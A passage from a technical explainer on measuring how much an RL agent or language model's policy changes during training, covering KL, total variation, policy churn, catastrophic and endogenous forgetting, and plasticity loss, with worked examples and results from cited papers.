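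Under Pinsker's inequality, total variation is never more than √(KL/2). For the change from 0.51 to 0.49, this bound is 0.02, which is almost exactly the true distance. For the lost habit of asking for confirmation, the bound is 0.55, but the true distance is 0.10. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* that the inequality is loose when the change is concentrated on a few options, so they recommend calculating both measures.

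Both measures also ignore how similar two actions are. If a robot that always steered 10 degrees to the left now always steers 11 degrees to the left, total variation is 1 and KL is infinite, the same values as if it had begun to steer right. The Wasserstein distance accounts for similarity by multiplying each portion of probability by how far it has to move, which gives 1 degree. Liu, Lu and colleagues, in *A Behavior-Aware Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, apply it to sequences of states, actions and rewards. They use a small network to turn each sequence into a point, then compare the points from successive periods of training. To judge whether a distance could be due to chance, they repeatedly shuffle points between the two sets and count how often the shuffled sets are at least as far apart.

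The result depends on the network that produces the points. A change in the environment also alters these sequences, even when the policy stays fixed. This helps Liu and colleagues, who want to detect such changes, but it makes the measure less useful for isolating a change in the policy.

### Complications in language models

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its action is the next token, and its state is all the text so far. With a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens, comparing full probability distributions takes a lot of memory, so a common shortcut is to compare only the probabilities of the token the model produced. PPO, the standard reinforcement-learning algorithm for these models, uses the ratio of that token's new probability to its old one. It typically removes the incentive to push this ratio outside the range 0.8 to 1.2.

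*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows that the ratio can be a misleading measure of how much a policy has changed. If a token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80, the ratio is 0.81, which is within the usual range, although 19% of the probability has moved. If a rare token goes from 0.0001 to 0.01, the ratio is 100, although only about 1% has moved. Total variation, which measures how much probability has moved overall, equals half the expected value of |ratio − 1| under the old policy, but a single token gives a very noisy estimate of that average.

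A model can also appear to differ from itself, because engineers usually generate text with one program and compute gradients with another, and the two round numbers differently. Qi and colleagues ran a 30-billion-parameter model in both programs with identical parameters and got measurably different probabilities. The ratio between the two probabilities varied greatly for rare tokens, while total variation was more stable. Li and colleagues add that in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some parts of the network, a tiny rounding difference can change which parts process the token and make its probability jump. An operator should therefore first measure the distance between a checkpoint and itself, and disregard any later change that is no larger.

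Averages can also hide a rare but drastic change. Li and colleagues prove this with two policies that are identical except in one state, where the KL is 1. If that state comes up with probability 0.001, the average KL is 0.001. Making the state rarer brings the average as close to zero as one likes, while the KL in that state remains 1. If the agent decides in that state whether to delete a customer's database, the average is the wrong measure. Reporting the largest per-state values alongside the average can reveal such changes, but only in states that were sampled.

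*Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the same KL can do more damage at the start of a response than at the end, because a shift in an early token affects all the text after it. An average over tokens gives early and late shifts the same weight.

### Churn

Schaul and colleagues introduced the term "policy churn" for rapid change in the greedy policy, most of which may be unnecessary. A greedy policy always takes its top action, so the total variation between two versions of it is either 0 or 1 in each state, and the average is the share of states in which the top action changed.

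Schaul and colleagues measured how often a single update changes an agent's top action. They used agents based on DQN, which learns a value for each action and usually takes the action with the highest value. DQN keeps an older copy of its network to stabilise learning. When this copy was exactly one update behind, the researchers ran both networks on states from the agent's store of past experience and counted how often the top action differed. Over 15 Atari games, the average was about 9% per update for DoubleDQN and 6% for R2D2, which has a very different design.

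Few practitioners expected policies to change this quickly. Schaul and colleagues asked more than 50 of them, including three of DQN's inventors, how many updates it takes for the greedy action to change in 10% of states. The median guess was 1,000, and the measured answer is about one. Even late in training on Pong, the greedy action changed in about 5% of states per update, far above the rate implied by the median guess. Over the ten million updates of a typical training run, the greedy action in an average state changes a million times. By comparison, an image classifier trained on handwritten digits changed its answer about ten times per image over its whole training.

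These changes do not simply add up. In the game Skiing, a policy differed almost as much from the next one as from the one 100 updates later, which suggests that many switches soon reverse. In Gravitar, the difference grew with the number of updates. Comparing a round's first and last checkpoints is therefore a better way to measure its net change than adding up the changes from each update.

Some change after an update is intended, at least in the states that the update used. Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, therefore define churn on a separate reference batch, B_ref, which shares no data with the training batch:

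churn = (1/|B_ref|) × Σ d(output after the update, output before it)

Here d is any measure of distance, such as KL, and the sum runs over the reference batch. The distinction matters little for the Atari agents, because DoubleDQN trains on 32 states at a time from a store of a million, but it matters much more for a fine-tuned agent. When the software agent trains on database queries, its behaviour on queries is supposed to change, so a reference batch of bug repairs measures side effects better.

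Tang and Berseth found churn in DoubleDQN and in three algorithms that train a policy network directly, PPO, TD3 and SAC. In PPO, churn undermines the limit on probability ratios because the limit applies only to the current training batch. Suppose an action's probability in some state has risen by a factor of 1.15, within the limit of 1.2. An update on other states can then raise it by another factor of 1.10, for a total of 1.265, even if no ratio in the current batch exceeds the limit.

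#### What causes churn?

Schaul and colleagues tested several explanations, including that the agent switches between actions with the same effect. They gave an agent three copies of every action. If this explanation were right, most switches would have been between copies, but they found no such pattern.

Another possible cause of churn is that an agent's data keep changing as its policy changes. The researchers trained DoubleDQN normally for 50 million frames and then continued with data from a fixed copy of the policy. The churn persisted, as it did when they replaced the agent's learning targets, which normally depend on its own changing value estimates, with the returns it had received.

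Churn did fall substantially with an algorithm that widens the gap between the value of the best action and the values of the others, presumably because small errors could no longer reverse their order. It also dropped sharply when the researchers froze most of the network, leaving only a linear function to learn. Their best explanation, which they present as a hypothesis, is that the updates are noisy and that every update to a deep network can affect all states. The experiments with frozen data and networks covered only five games, with three runs each.

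#### Is less churn better?

Some churn can help, because an agent that learns by trial and error has to try different actions. DoubleDQN normally does this by choosing a random action 1% of the time. When Schaul and colleagues removed the random actions, the agent still learned well in many games, since its changing policy supplied enough variety. When they instead removed most of the churn from its behaviour, by having it act with a copy of the network that changed only every 7,500 updates, performance fell in some games. Removing both often made performance collapse completely.

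However, most of the benefit required far less policy change than actually occurred. Refreshing the acting copy about every 1,000 updates was enough. This benefit applies to training, so it isn't a reason to want unexplained changes in an agent already released to users.

Low churn can be a sign of failure. In the game Freeway, one of three runs learned to play well while the other two collapsed to a score of zero, and the failed runs had much lower churn. Where the changes occur also matters. In the small game Catch, churn after convergence was mostly in states where the choice of action made no difference, while changes to critical actions became increasingly rare. An average that counts all states equally would not show this improvement.

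### Which states to sample

Every average in this section depends on the states in the sample. Suppose that after training on database queries, the software agent's policy has changed by a total variation of 0.30 on queries and 0.02 on bug repairs. The operator could correctly report 0.30 from a sample of queries, 0.02 from a sample of bug repairs or 0.16 from an equal mix.

States from the new task are the easiest to get, because the operator already has them. Shenfeld and colleagues use them because a large model has too many earlier abilities for anyone to sample them all. Many training algorithms also limit KL on new-task inputs. But most of the change on those inputs may be what the training was meant to produce. Luo and colleagues argue that KL on the new task can substitute for KL on an old one only when the two tasks are similar enough.

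They therefore measure change on the old tasks. After each round, they take prompts from every earlier task and generate responses with the checkpoint saved at the end of that task. At each token, they compute the KL divergence between that checkpoint and the current one, given the same preceding text, then average over tokens. This requires the old prompts, which an operator may have had to delete for privacy reasons.

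The result also depends on which policy produces the states within a task. If the old policy produces them, the sample leaves out situations that only the new policy gets into. For example, a retrained agent might start running a command that its predecessor never used, and then handle the resulting error messages badly. The comparison would detect the new command but not the bad handling. If the new policy produces the states, the sample can miss situations that only the old policy got into. An agent that has stopped running tests no longer sees failed tests, so the comparison can't detect that it has also forgotten how to respond to them.

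The direction of KL usually goes with this choice. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that reverse KL uses samples from the current policy. Luo and colleagues compute forward KL on text from the old policy. The standard KL penalty in GRPO, a variant of PPO, uses reverse KL on new-task prompts, so it differs from their measure in both direction and prompts. Before an agent is released to users, it seems best to run both policies on old tasks and report the KL from each set of samples separately.

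### How much forgetting a given KL allows

Luo and colleagues prove that a small enough KL on an old task guarantees a small loss on it. Suppose the agent writes a response of H tokens and then receives a reward. Let B be the largest possible difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt, which is 1 if success earns 1 and failure earns 0. The proof has four steps:

1. For a given prompt, let P and Q be the probabilities that the old and new policies assign to each complete response. Turning P into Q moves a share TV(P,Q) of the probability, and moving it can change the reward by at most B. The expected reward therefore changes by at most B × TV(P,Q).
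2. By Pinsker's inequality, TV(P,Q) is at most √(KL(P‖Q)/2).
3. When the reward is averaged over prompts, the average of these square roots is at most the square root of the average KL, because the square root curve bends downwards (Jensen's inequality).
4. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, and the logarithm of a product is a sum. KL(P‖Q) is therefore the sum of the KLs at each token, averaged over text written by the old policy. If K is the mean KL per token on the old task, this sum averages H × K over the prompts.

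Together these steps give:

fall in old-task return ≤ B × √(H × K/2)

With B = 1, the largest falls that the bound allows are:

| Mean KL per token | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000005 | 0.016 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| 0.00001 | 0.022 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| 0.0008 | 0.20 | 0.63 | 2.0 |
| 0.002 | 0.32 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

A success rate can't fall by more than 1, so the bound is uninformative wherever the table shows 1 or more. For responses of 1,000 tokens, this happens once the mean KL reaches 0.002. The third row uses the KL of a change from (0.51, 0.49) to (0.49, 0.51). Even if every token changed by only that much, the bound would still allow the success rate to fall by 63 percentage points. The bound guarantees a loss of at most five points only if the mean KL is 0.000005 or less, which may be smaller than the KL caused by rounding differences between two programs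 running the same model.

The bound describes the worst case. A model that has only started to phrase its answers differently can have a high KL without having forgotten anything. The bound therefore doesn't show how well KL predicts forgetting in practice, which has to be tested empirically.

A similar bound uses total variation. The chance that the two policies diverge at any point during a response is at most the sum of the total variation distances at each step, so the fall in return is at most B × H × the mean total variation. The earlier agent that makes 49 of its 50 decisions as before but never saves the file has a mean total variation of 0.02. The bound therefore allows a fall of 50 × 0.02 = 1, and the agent's success rate fell from 90% to zero. The KL bound sets no limit in this case, because KL is infinite when the new policy never takes the old action. But for a change of 0.02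 at each of 1,000 tokens, the KL bound is tighter, at 0.63 compared with 20 for the total variation bound. An operator can calculate both and use the smaller.

Long outputs cause a similar problem for the theory behind PPO and related algorithms, which bounds the error in the predicted benefit of an update. Li and colleagues calculate that for 4,096 tokens and a maximum KL of 0.0001 per token, the classical bound is 1,677, when the reward itself is at most 1. With an additional assumption about the KL of the whole response, their best new bound is 8.2, which is still too large to guarantee anything in that example.

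All these bounds assume that the old task has not changed. They still hold if an agent's tools return unpredictable results, as long as the probability of each result for a given command stays the same. A frozen policy has a KL of zero but can still fail when its environment changes, as on the Rusting Pendulum, so the operator also has to test the agent in the current environment.

### Why distance between weights is a poor substitute

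Measuring how far the network's weights (its parameters) have moved is not a substitute for sampling states, because very different weights can produce the same behaviour. If two units in a hidden layer exchange places, along with all their connections, the weights change but the output stays exactly the same. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) reports a similar effect in 50 models trained separately on the same problem in number theory. Their weights were far apart, yet on average two models agreed on 99.2% of test predictions.

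The reverse also happens, as churn shows: a single small update can change the preferred action in a tenth of all states.

Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording (2018), in *Measuring and regularizing networks in function space*, tested how well the distance between networks' weights reflects the distance between their outputs. They saved copies of an image classifier throughout its training and compared the two distances, measuring outputs on the same images. A given change in the weights generally changed the outputs more early in training than later. For most of training, the two distances between one pass through the data and the next were negatively correlated, so larger changes in the weights tended to go with smaller changes in the outputs. The two distances from the starting point did rise together, but the relationship between them still changed during training.

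Weight distance is also a weak predictor of forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small network to recognise digits and items of clothing, fine-tuned it to tell even digits from odd ones, and measured how much it forgot about clothing. Forward KL on the digits explained 96% of the variation in forgetting between models, while three measures of weight change explained between 34% and 58%. *Retaining by Doing* (2025), however, reports a correlation of only 0.52 between KL and forgetting in larger language models. Counting how many weights have changed is no better than measuring weight distance. Shenfeld and colleagues found that reinforcement learning seemed to leave many weights untouched only because their 16-bit number format rounded small updates away. With 32-bit numbers, the models performed identically but no longer had many untouched weights.

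A better approach is to weight each movement by its effect on behaviour. When the new weights equal the old ones, KL is zero and at its minimum, so for small movements it grows with their squares. Luo and colleagues use this to derive an approximation:

KL ≈ ½ Σ F_k × (change in weight k)²

The Fisher information F_k is the average squared sensitivity of the log-probability of the agent's actions to weight k. If two weights with Fisher values of 1,000 and 0.1 both move by 0.01, the first contributes 0.05 to KL and the second 0.000005. This approximation of KL holds only near the old weights, and this version ignores interactions between weights. That may be why a Fisher-weighted distance explained only 58% of the variation in forgetting in the experiment by Shenfeld and colleagues.

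Comparing outputs directly is usually practical. Benjamin and colleagues found that a few hundred examples were enough to estimate the distance between two networks' outputs to within a few percent. But that distance is an average, and a sample large enough to estimate it can still miss a rare change. If a policy has changed only in a state that comes up one time in a thousand, a random sample of 300 states has a 74% chance of not including that state.

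## Why does new training erase old behaviour?

New training erases old behaviour mainly because a network uses the same weights for every task, so an update for the new task changes how the agent handles the old ones. In reinforcement learning, the agent's behaviour also determines what data it learns from, so it can stop practising a skill it still needs, even when the task hasn't changed.

### Conflicting gradients

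Let J_A be the software agent's average reward on bug repair and J_B its average reward on database queries. Each has a gradient, g_A or g_B, which lists how fast that reward rises as each weight increases. A training step on queries adds αg_B to the weights. For a small step, the effect on bug repair is

change in J_A ≈ α × (g_A · g_B)

The dot product g_A · g_B multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds up the results. Practising queries also improves bug repair if the dot product is positive, and makes it worse if the dot product is negative. Riemer, Cases and colleagues (2018) call these effects transfer and interference in *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference*.

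Suppose a network has only two weights, with g_A = (3, 1), g_B = (−2, 2) and α = 0.01. The dot product is −6 + 2 = −4, so a step on queries raises J_B by 0.08 and lowers J_A by 0.04. The conflict comes from the first weight, which should rise for bug repair and fall for queries. If the agent trained on both tasks at once, the step would be α(g_A + g_B) = 0.01 × (1, 3), which would raise J_A by 0.06 and J_B by 0.04, so the agent can improve on both tasks despite the conflict. In a round with no bug repairs, the update doesn't include g_A, so nothing corrects the drop in J_A.

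An agent that has fully learned bug repair starts the next round with g_A close to zero, so the first few steps do little harm. The conflict appears as the weights move away from the old solution. Suppose a single weight works best at 0 for bug repair and at 1 for queries, and the error on each task is the squared distance from the weight's best value for that task. Training on queries alone takes the weight to 1, where the error on bug repair is 1. Training on both takes it to 0.5, where each error is 0.25. A larger network may have settings that suit both tasks, but training on queries alone does not steer the weights towards them.

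Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen demonstrated the problem in 1989 with a small network that learned addition. It learned 17 sums involving the number one, then began training on 17 sums involving the number two. After a single learning trial on the twos sums, it could no longer answer the ones sums properly. Its answers to 1 + 2 and 2 + 1 also got much worse, although both sums were in both sets. McCloskey and Cohen called this catastrophic interference, and most researchers now call it catastrophic forgetting. In a second experiment, a network easily learned two lists of associations when it trained on them together, but lost the first list when it trained on them one after the other. Adding hidden units, changing the learning rate and freezing some connections did not solve the problem.

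If two tasks used entirely separate weights, the dot product of their gradients would be zero, and learning one could neither harm nor help the other. Riemer and colleagues therefore argue that simply reducing the overlap between tasks' weights is a poor solution for an agent that has more to learn.

*The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (Nguyen, La and colleagues, 2025) applies the same calculation to reinforcement learning on language models. When a model trains on one response to one problem, the log-probability of a response to another problem changes by about η × K × A. Here η is the learning rate, K is the dot product of the gradients of the two log-probabilities, and A is the advantage, which is how far the first response's reward exceeded what was expected. A correct solution to the other problem can therefore become less likely when the update reinforces a response whose gradient conflicts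 with that solution's (K negative, A positive), or when it suppresses a wrong response that resembles the solution (K positive, A negative). An update that lowers a log-probability by 0.025 leaves the response with 97.5% of its former probability, but 100 such updates leave it with 8%.

Calculating K directly for a large model takes a lot of computation, so Nguyen and colleagues tracked the log-probability of correct solutions generated by the original model. As they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, these log-probabilities fell, although the model's single-attempt accuracy rose. Its pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 attempts is correct, dropped below the original model's after about 300 steps. Larger falls in log-probability correlated with larger falls in pass@128, but this is only weak evidence that interference caused the decline, because both quantities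 measure how likely the model is to produce correct solutions.

*The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) compares gradients directly and finds little conflict between those of correct and incorrect responses, either within one problem or across the training data. This comparison tests whether wrong answers cancel out what a model learns from right ones, but not whether learning to solve one problem gradually makes correct solutions to another less likely.

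### When the agent stops visiting old situations

Engineers choose the data for supervised fine-tuning, but a reinforcement-learning agent practises only in the states that its current policy reaches. Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, showed that this can destroy abilities the agent needs for the very task it is training on. They divide a task's states into "close" states, which the agent visits from the start, and "far" states, which it can reach only by getting through the close ones. They describe two ways in which the agent forgets how to act in far states:

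- State coverage gap: the agent starts out skilled in the far states but not in the close ones. While it learns to handle the close states, it forgets what to do in the far ones.
- Imperfect cloning gap: the agent starts as a slightly flawed copy of an expert. Its errors compound, so it seldom gets as far as the expert did. While training corrects its early mistakes, its later skills deteriorate.

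Small flaws can greatly change which states an agent visits. If a copy has a 2% chance of making a fatal mistake at each step and the far states begin after 100 steps, it reaches them in only 13% of episodes.

A toy problem called AppleRetrieval is simple enough to show the link with gradients. An agent walks right along a line to fetch an apple, then left to bring it home. It observes the number −c on the way out and c on the way back, and it moves right with probability σ(w × observation + b), where the function σ turns any number into a probability. The agent starts with weights w and b trained only on the return trip.

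To make "right" more likely on the way out, training moves (w, b) in the direction (−c, 1). To make "left" more likely on the way back, it moves them in the direction (−c, −1). The dot product of these directions is c² − 1. If c = 2, it is 3, so practising the outward trip also helps the return trip. If c = 0.5, it is −0.75, so practising the outward trip damages the return trip. Wołczyk and colleagues did find more forgetting with smaller values of c. They also found more when they moved the apple further away, because the agent then seldom reached the return trip early in training.

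#### Evidence from games and robots

Their largest experiment used NetHack, a game in which a player explores a randomly generated dungeon. The starting policy was a network trained to imitate AutoAscend, a rule-based program, from 115 billion recorded steps. It scored 5,218 points on average but rarely left the first level, an example of the imperfect cloning gap. Ordinary fine-tuning with reinforcement learning lowered its score to 647, below the 776 of an agent trained from scratch. When the researchers added a penalty for departing from the starting policy, fine-tuning raised the score to 10,588, about twice the previous best for a neural network.

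To check whether the agent had lost its later skills, they had AutoAscend play until it reached a given level and then let the agent take over. The ordinary fine-tuned agent got worse on both levels tested. One was Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle that gives no immediate reward but unlocks valuable equipment. Interference may not be the only reason for the loss on Sokoban, since the agent also had a short-term incentive to do other things.

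The penalty may not explain the whole NetHack gain, because the researchers also switched off a bonus for random behaviour when they used retention methods. They tested only one type of character, so the size of the gain may differ for others.

The other two experiments tested the state coverage gap. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the agent first learned to play from Room 7 onwards and then had to play from the beginning. It took about 20 million steps to reach Room 7 again, and by then its success rate there had fallen considerably. The rate then rose but did not return to its original level. With retention methods, the rate stayed roughly constant.

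In the third experiment, a simulated robot arm from the Meta-World benchmark had to hammer in a nail, push an object, unplug a peg and push an object around a wall in one episode. The arm could already do the last two stages, but during ordinary fine-tuning it forgot both while learning the first two, and overall it did about as well as an arm trained from scratch. With the best retention method, which kept training it to reproduce the old policy's actions in stored states, it completed all four stages in 80% of episodes. The network had a separate output layer for each stage, so the interference must have occurred in the layers the stages shared.

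Forgetting depended on the order of the stages. When the two familiar stages came first, the agent did not forget them, and ordinary fine-tuning worked about as well as the retention methods. This is good evidence for the proposed mechanism, because the skills were the same and only the time before the agent could practise them had changed. Larger networks did not reliably forget less, but the largest tested had only four layers of 1,024 units.

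In a further test, the arm faced the same two tasks twice, first with every observation shifted by a constant and then in the familiar form. A shift of 0.01 caused no forgetting of the familiar versions, 0.1 caused some, and 1 caused total forgetting. A fairly small difference between old and new situations can therefore cause forgetting.

### Forgetting on a fixed dataset

Language models can forget in a similar way even when they keep training on the same problems. Shen and colleagues call this endogenous forgetting because the training process itself causes it, rather than a new task or dataset.

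Algorithms such as GRPO compare each response with others to the same prompt. The model might write eight responses, with a reward of 1 for each correct one and 0 for each wrong one. In the version that Shen and colleagues used, a response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward. If six responses are correct, they each get an advantage of 0.25, and the two wrong ones each get −0.75. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes no gradient.

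If the model solves a prompt with probability p, the chance that a group of eight responses gives any gradient is 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸:

| Probability of solving the prompt | Chance of a gradient |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.8% |
| 0.01 | 7.7% |
| 0.50 | 99% |
| 0.95 | 34% |
| 0.99 | 7.7% |

Training therefore concentrates on prompts that the model solves only some of the time, and these change as the policy changes. Once the model has mastered a prompt, that prompt almost drops out of training, but updates for other prompts keep changing the weights it depends on. If its success probability slips to 0.95, the prompt gives a gradient on about a third of visits, and training can restore the lost performance. If the probability falls to 0.001, the prompt gives a gradient on only about 1 visit in 125, so the model may never relearn it. Shen and colleagues accordingly distinguish prompts that the model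 repeatedly learns and forgets from those that it loses permanently.

The responses that the model learns from also change. Even on a single prompt, it generates responses using only its current methods, so training does not reinforce a method it has stopped using. This also applies to versions of PPO that estimate advantages with a separate network, where equal rewards need not produce a zero gradient.

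*Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) looked for such losses by retesting prompts on which every response had been correct. In 269 of 1,275 retests, about 21%, the model gave both correct and incorrect responses. Chance could explain much of this. With eight responses per prompt, the paper's usual number, a model with a constant 97% chance of getting each response right would make at least one mistake in 22% of retests.

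Their comparison of review times is more convincing. Starting from the same checkpoint, they returned mastered prompts to training either at once or after a delay of 5, 10, 20 or 40 steps. The longer the delay, the worse the retention compared with prompts reviewed at once. Chance errors should affect both groups equally, so they do not explain this pattern.

#### The same data in a different order

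Shen and colleagues tested whether the changing data cause forgetting by separating the data from the reinforcement learning that produced them. They ran GRPO and saved the responses with a positive advantage. They then trained two copies of the original model on these responses by supervised fine-tuning, with one pass through the data and identical settings. One copy received the responses in the order GRPO produced them, and the other in random order.

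They repeated this in six combinations of model and subject, with Knights and Knaves logic puzzles among the subjects. The table gives the results in percentages, with the ordered copy first and the shuffled copy second. Unrecovered loss is the average fall from each prompt's best earlier success rate.

| Subject and model | Pass@1 | Pass@64 | Unrecovered loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, Qwen2.5-3B | 51.0 / 47.9 | 79.6 / 79.2 | 9.5 / 7.2 |
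| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-3B | 23.2 / 26.0 | 51.9 / 59.4 | 7.9 / 3.6 |
| Mathematics, Llama-3.2-3B | 21.5 / 22.2 | 46.8 / 52.1 | 7.3 / 4.4 |
| Coding, Qwen2.5-3B | 66.1 / 64.8 | 84.7 / 85.1 | 4.7 / 2.9 |
| Coding, Llama-3.2-3B | 53.2 / 57.0 | 71.2 / 77.6 | 12.4 / 4.3 |
| Coding, Qwen3-1.7B | 61.7 / 62.8 | 77.6 / 79.3 | 7.3 / 2.8 |

The ordered copy forgot more in all six cases. The effect was largest for Llama on coding, where shuffling removed about two-thirds of the unrecovered loss. It removed only about a quarter for the logic puzzles.

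The copies trained in the original order also made larger gains during training in every case, and in two cases these gains outweighed the extra forgetting. Qwen2.5-3B ended with a higher pass@1 on logic puzzles and coding when it trained in order, and a slightly higher pass@64 on logic puzzles. This may be because the ordered copies finish training on responses from the later, more capable policy.

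Missing gradients from mastered prompts cannot fully explain the result. When Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment with responses from all-correct groups included, the ordered copies still had a greater unrecovered loss in all six cases. The gradual change in the responses probably also contributes.

The experiment shows that the order of the data matters, but it does not reproduce reinforcement learning exactly. A live agent that began to forget would produce different data, which could repair the loss or make it worse. The agent also cannot shuffle its data this way, because it has not yet produced the later responses.

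In one of their experiments with actual reinforcement learning, the loss reinforced itself. Qwen2.5-3B, trained on addition puzzles in which letters stand for digits, largely stopped improving within 150 steps, as the share of training prompts that gave a gradient dropped to zero. At the end, its pass@1 and pass@64 were both 31.8%, so it solved some puzzles essentially every time and the rest never. When the researchers also trained the model on its own earlier successes, pass@1 reached 58.6%.

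In the run without those earlier successes, the unrecovered loss was only 0.2 percentage points, because a fall from a 1% chance of success to zero barely affects an average. But that small chance can matter a lot for further training, since without it the model has no correct response to learn from. All these experiments used models with at most 8 billion parameters, and Shen and colleagues suggest that larger models may show less interference.

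### Has the agent lost the ability?

An agent that fails an old task may have lost the ability to do it, or it may still have the ability but no longer use it when asked. The second problem is usually easier to fix.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) give a clear example of the second problem in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*. They trained a small language model on facts, such as home towns, about two groups of invented people. The two groups had no possible answers in common. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on new people whose answers all came from the second group's list. Its recall of the first group collapsed and then partly recovered. The model never saw those facts again, so they must have survived the collapse. A slower and more lasting decline followed.

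The collapse came from a shift in scores shared by all the old facts about a given attribute. For example, suppose the model gives the correct town, Boston, a score of 5 and its closest rival from the second list a score of 3. If fine-tuning adds 4 to every town on the second list, the rival wins 7 to 5. The model now answers wrongly, but Boston still ranks first among the towns on its own list. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the average shift from the model's scores, only the slow decline remained. They attribute this decline to changes specific to each fact, which accumulate and do not reverse.

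The researchers found a similar collapse in OLMo 2 1B, a language model trained on ordinary text. Its recall of old facts recovered on its own when the new facts were arbitrary, but not when they linked real products to their manufacturers. A product's type gives a clue to its manufacturer, so the shift probably remained useful for those new facts. In both cases, removing the largest single direction from the change in each weight matrix restored most of the lost recall, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect.

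*Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) proposes a simpler way to tell the two problems apart. When the score has fallen, it counts the forgetting as spurious if the network's internal representations of the task have moved less than a set distance, and as true if they have moved further. This rule could classify recoverable knowledge as lost, because in experiments by Palit and colleagues the representations moved a long way together while the differences between facts survived.

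Other tests look for the ability itself:

- Ask in other ways. If a different prompt brings back the old behaviour, or one of 64 attempts succeeds, the agent has not lost the ability completely.
- Train a linear probe, a simple classifier that tries to read the old answers from the network's internal activations. Success shows that the information is still there, but not that the agent can act on it.
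- Retrain briefly on a few old examples. If the agent recovers much faster than one that never had the ability, some of it probably survived.

The relearning test should compare the software agent with a copy of the original model that was trained on database queries but never on bug repair. Without this control, if the agent relearns bug repair quickly after training on queries, this may only show that it is good at programming.

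*Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) applies a test of this kind to models that researchers had made to forget certain data. After seeing five of the forgotten examples again, models treated with two of the methods regained 90% accuracy sooner than models retrained without the data. Some information about the data had therefore survived, even though the models' outputs had suggested otherwise. A model treated with a third method recovered within four or five epochs, but its accuracy on the data it was supposed to retain was 0%. Testers should therefore check the agent's other abilities as well as how quickly it recovers.

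By this standard, the robot arm in the experiments by Wołczyk and colleagues had lost most of what it knew. When one new stage came before the two familiar ones, its forward transfer to them was only 0.18 and 0.28, with wide margins of error. A score of 0 means the arm learned no faster than from scratch. With four new stages, the scores were 0.00 and 0.03. With the best retention method, all the scores were above 0.9. These scores cover the whole training period, including the time before the arm reached the familiar stages, so they measure relearning only indirectly. But even after relearning the last stage, the arm gave its original actions a lower probability than before, which suggests that it had found a new solution.

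An agent can retain part of a behaviour even when its success rate is zero, especially in tasks that require many actions. If it needs 20 correct actions in a row and the probability of each falls from 0.99 to 0.70, its success rate falls from 82% to less than 0.1%. After 100,000 steps of fine-tuning, the robot arm never completed the last stage, but it still gave a high probability to some of the correct actions. By 500,000 steps, those probabilities had collapsed as well.

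## Why do some agents collapse or stop learning after long training?

Long training can erase old skills. It can also leave a network less able to learn anything new (plasticity loss) or make the policy fail at the task it is being trained on (policy collapse). Retraining on old examples may restore forgotten skills, but it won't help much if the network has stopped learning from examples.

### Telling the failures apart

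Each failure shows up on a different learning curve. With forgetting, the score on an old task falls while the agent learns new tasks as quickly as before. With plasticity loss, the agent learns new tasks more slowly each round, or its scores on them level off lower. With policy collapse, the score on the current task reaches a high level, then drops sharply and stays low although training continues.

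A poor curve on a new task may only mean that the task is hard. Tang, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Plasticity Loss in Continual Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Churn*, therefore compare the agent with one that has good plasticity, such as a fresh network that trains on the same task. They average each one's score over the whole round, and plasticity loss means that the gap grows over the rounds:

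gap in round j = J_fresh(j) − J(j)

Suppose the software agent averages 0.60, 0.50 and 0.40 over rounds A, B and C, and fresh networks average 0.60, 0.55 and 0.60. The gap between them grows from zero to 0.05 and then 0.20. Half of the agent's decline from A to B is due to B being harder, but its further decline in C is not due to difficulty, since fresh networks score higher on C than on B. For an agent built on a language model, the fresh network should be a copy of the original model, because a randomly initialised one could hardly learn these tasks.

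Plasticity loss can be severe. *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that DQN and Rainbow agents lost much of their ability to learn when their environment kept changing, and that only a tiny fraction of their units still produced any output. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) found severe losses in image classifiers over thousands of tasks, so the problem also occurs in models that don't gather their own data. *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Juliani and Ash, 2024) found plasticity loss throughout on-policy training when the environment shifted.

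### What changes inside the network

Researchers have proposed several causes, and more than one may affect the same agent. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (Liu and Mou, 2026) reviews many of them.

**Dormant units.** A unit in a hidden layer adds up its weighted inputs and passes the sum through an activation function, commonly ReLU, which turns negative sums into zero. If an update makes a unit's sum negative for every input the agent meets, the unit always outputs zero. Its gradient is also zero, so later updates cannot change its incoming weights. It can recover only if earlier layers start sending it different inputs.

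The dormant-neuron ratio is the share of units that are nearly inactive. For each unit i, a researcher averages the size of its output over a batch of inputs and divides by the average for its layer:

s_i = mean |h_i| / layer average of mean |h|

A unit is dormant if s_i is below a threshold τ, often 0.1. If four units have average outputs of 2.0, 1.5, 0.45 and 0.05, the layer average is 1.0, so only the last unit is dormant and the share of dormant units is 25%.

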